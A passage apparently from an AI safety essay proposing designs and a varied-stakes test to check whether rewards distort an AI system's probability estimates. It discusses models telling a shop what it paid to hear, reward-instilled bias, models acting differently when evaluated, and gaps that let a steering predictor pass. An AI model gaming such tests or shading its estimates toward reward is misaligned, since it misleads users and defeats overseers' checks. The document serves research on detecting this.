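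A system that has to keep learning needs looser limits. Its designers could reserve part of its data for a random sample that the policy can't influence. Suppose half of the reviews in the kettle system's data are five-star reviews that the policy fetched, with a fault rate of 1%, and half come from a random sample of buyers, with a fault rate of 10%. If nothing distinguishes the two halves, the world model will estimate a fault rate of 5.5%, which is too low for an ordinary buyer. If every review has a label showing how the system obtained it, the model can learn both rates and use 10% when someone asks about an ordinary buyer.

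The notes an AI system keeps in memory also need labels that show their source. A sales model might write "this kettle is safe" in its memory because similar notes have led to good ratings, then read the line a week later as if it were a finding, like a Credamite who has forgotten that he willed his belief. It would help to rewrite notes the way the Scientist AI rewrites its training data, so that the line becomes "the sales system wrote that this kettle is safe".

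The obvious drawback is slower learning, since a system under strict limits would forgo the gains that SEAL made by writing its own lessons. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more generally that a system can't learn what causes what unless it can act or already has some assumptions about causes. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and hospital records show that patients on the drug die more often. Researchers couldn't tell from the records alone whether the drug is harmful, but they could find out by running a trial that assigned it at random.

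A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The post's author answered that a system relying on human judgments would only be indexing human knowledge. This goes too far, because a system can learn from randomised trials that people have run and work out consequences that nobody has noticed. But it would depend on people to choose the trials. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this dependence. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI would average over them and not try to find out which was right.

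Limits on the system do not restrict the people around it. A manufacturer can fill the permitted data with favourable reviews, and text that the system has published may return to it in a later collection of web pages. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse deliberate manipulation of the data. They think it would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they are considering data chosen to cause a large and complicated harm. Much less manipulation would be needed to make a model rate a particular kettle slightly too highly.

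### Varying the stakes and keeping the evidence fixed

Alston's offer informally tested whether a reward could change a belief while the evidence stayed the same. Researchers could test an AI system in a similar way. Changing the stakes may properly affect what the system does, as a larger prize affects whether the walker takes the pill, but it should not affect how probable the system thinks something is.

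One way to run the test would be as follows:

1. Collect 200 inspection reports on kettles that leave it uncertain whether the kettle passed its final safety test. The researchers know the results and the system doesn't.
2. Put each report, word for word, into three prompts. In one, the shop gets a bonus if the system gives a high probability of a pass. In another, it gets the bonus for a low probability. In the last, it gets the bonus whatever the system says.
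3. Toss a coin to decide which answer each offer rewards, and tell the system about the coin. Otherwise an offer could be evidence, since a shop that pays for a favourable report may have something to hide.
4. Start a new conversation for each prompt, with no memory of the others and the same limit on reasoning.
5. Record the stated probability. Then ask how much money the shop should set aside for refunds, with costs that make the best amount depend on whether the kettle really is safe. If possible, read a probe as well.
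6. Repeat everything with bonuses of different sizes.
7. Add decisive evidence to some reports and check that the probability changes. A system that always says 0.5 would otherwise pass.

Suppose the stated probability averages 0.62 when a high answer pays, 0.54 when a low answer pays and 0.58 when the bonus is fixed. The gap between the first two is 8 percentage points. If the differences between paired prompts have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error for 200 reports is 0.20/√200, or about 0.014, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. If the refund money changes with the stated probability, the system is acting on the new figure, but if it stays the same, the system has probably only told the shop what it was paid to say.

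A more ordinary explanation would be that the system thinks harder when more is at stake and reaches a better estimate, so the protocol limits its reasoning. Comparing each paid prompt with the fixed bonus would also help, because high stakes in either direction might push every estimate from 0.58 to 0.52, for instance, and the two paid prompts would then show no difference.

The test's most serious gap is that it varies the stakes only while the model is running. A model that was rewarded in training for calling kettles safe may give an estimate of 0.95 in all three prompts and pass perfectly. Comparing its estimates with the real results would expose the error, because far fewer than 95% of the kettles would have passed. To find out whether reward caused it, researchers would have to vary the stakes during training. They could give two copies of a model the same evidence and opposite rewards,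 then ask both for estimates with no bonus on offer.

Bengio and colleagues define a related mathematical test. They imagine shuffling possible futures that are equally probable given the past, and require the Predictor's answers to change to match. In their example, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor's published probability of an upward move is between a quarter and three-quarters, it becomes the real probability, so the Predictor could steer the counter. The two directions are symmetric, so a neutral Predictor that gives 0.6 for an upward move at +3 has to give 0.4 at −3. A Predictor steering the counter towards +5 would have to favour upward moves at both positions, so it would fail the test.

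But a Predictor that steered the counter towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. The kettle test has the same weakness. It detects only sensitivity to the stakes that the researchers thought to vary, so a system influenced by something else would look neutral. Bengio and colleagues warn that their condition is hard to test from a system's outputs, and they offer it mainly as a standard that training should meet. They also cite work showing that models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

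Other consistency checks can add to the test. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether leading language models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. If a kettle has a 30% chance of containing a faulty switch, and would pass inspection 20% of the time with the fault and 90% without it, the overall chance of a pass must be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. A model that raised its estimate of a pass to 0.85 for a bonus would break the rule unless it also adjusted the other figures to match.

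### How the designs compare

Several of these designs make up for weaknesses in the others. Limits on a system's data prevent a policy from choosing one-sided evidence for a separate world model, and varying the stakes during training can show whether a stop-gradient has worked. Selection by developers and customers is harder to block because it happens outside the system.

| Design | What it imitates in people | Main cost | Evidence so far | Main leak |
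|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate world model | Separate learning signals for prediction and reward | Capacity spent on details that don't affect decisions | A hypothesis about the brain | The policy chooses the data, and developers choose between systems by reward |
| Scientist AI | Practical reasons have no effect on estimates of probability | Training a large new model from the start | A theorem whose main assumptions are untested | Mistaken estimates of harm, and goals in the surrounding code |
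| Calibration reward | Nothing; it makes accuracy pay | Needs questions with known answers | Damani and colleagues cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on one task | Other rewards for confidence |
| Reasoning hidden from graders | Protection for the processes that monitor thoughts | A lost training signal and more computing | Mixed results from OpenAI | Retraining until the monitor is silent |
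| Limits on data and memory | Nothing; it closes indirect routes that people can use | Slower learning and fewer experiments | Argument, with no direct test | Other people choose the data |
| Varied-stakes test | Nothing; it checks whether estimates resist an offer like Alston's | Many matched trials, and extra training runs | A proposal | Beliefs that reward instilled before the test |
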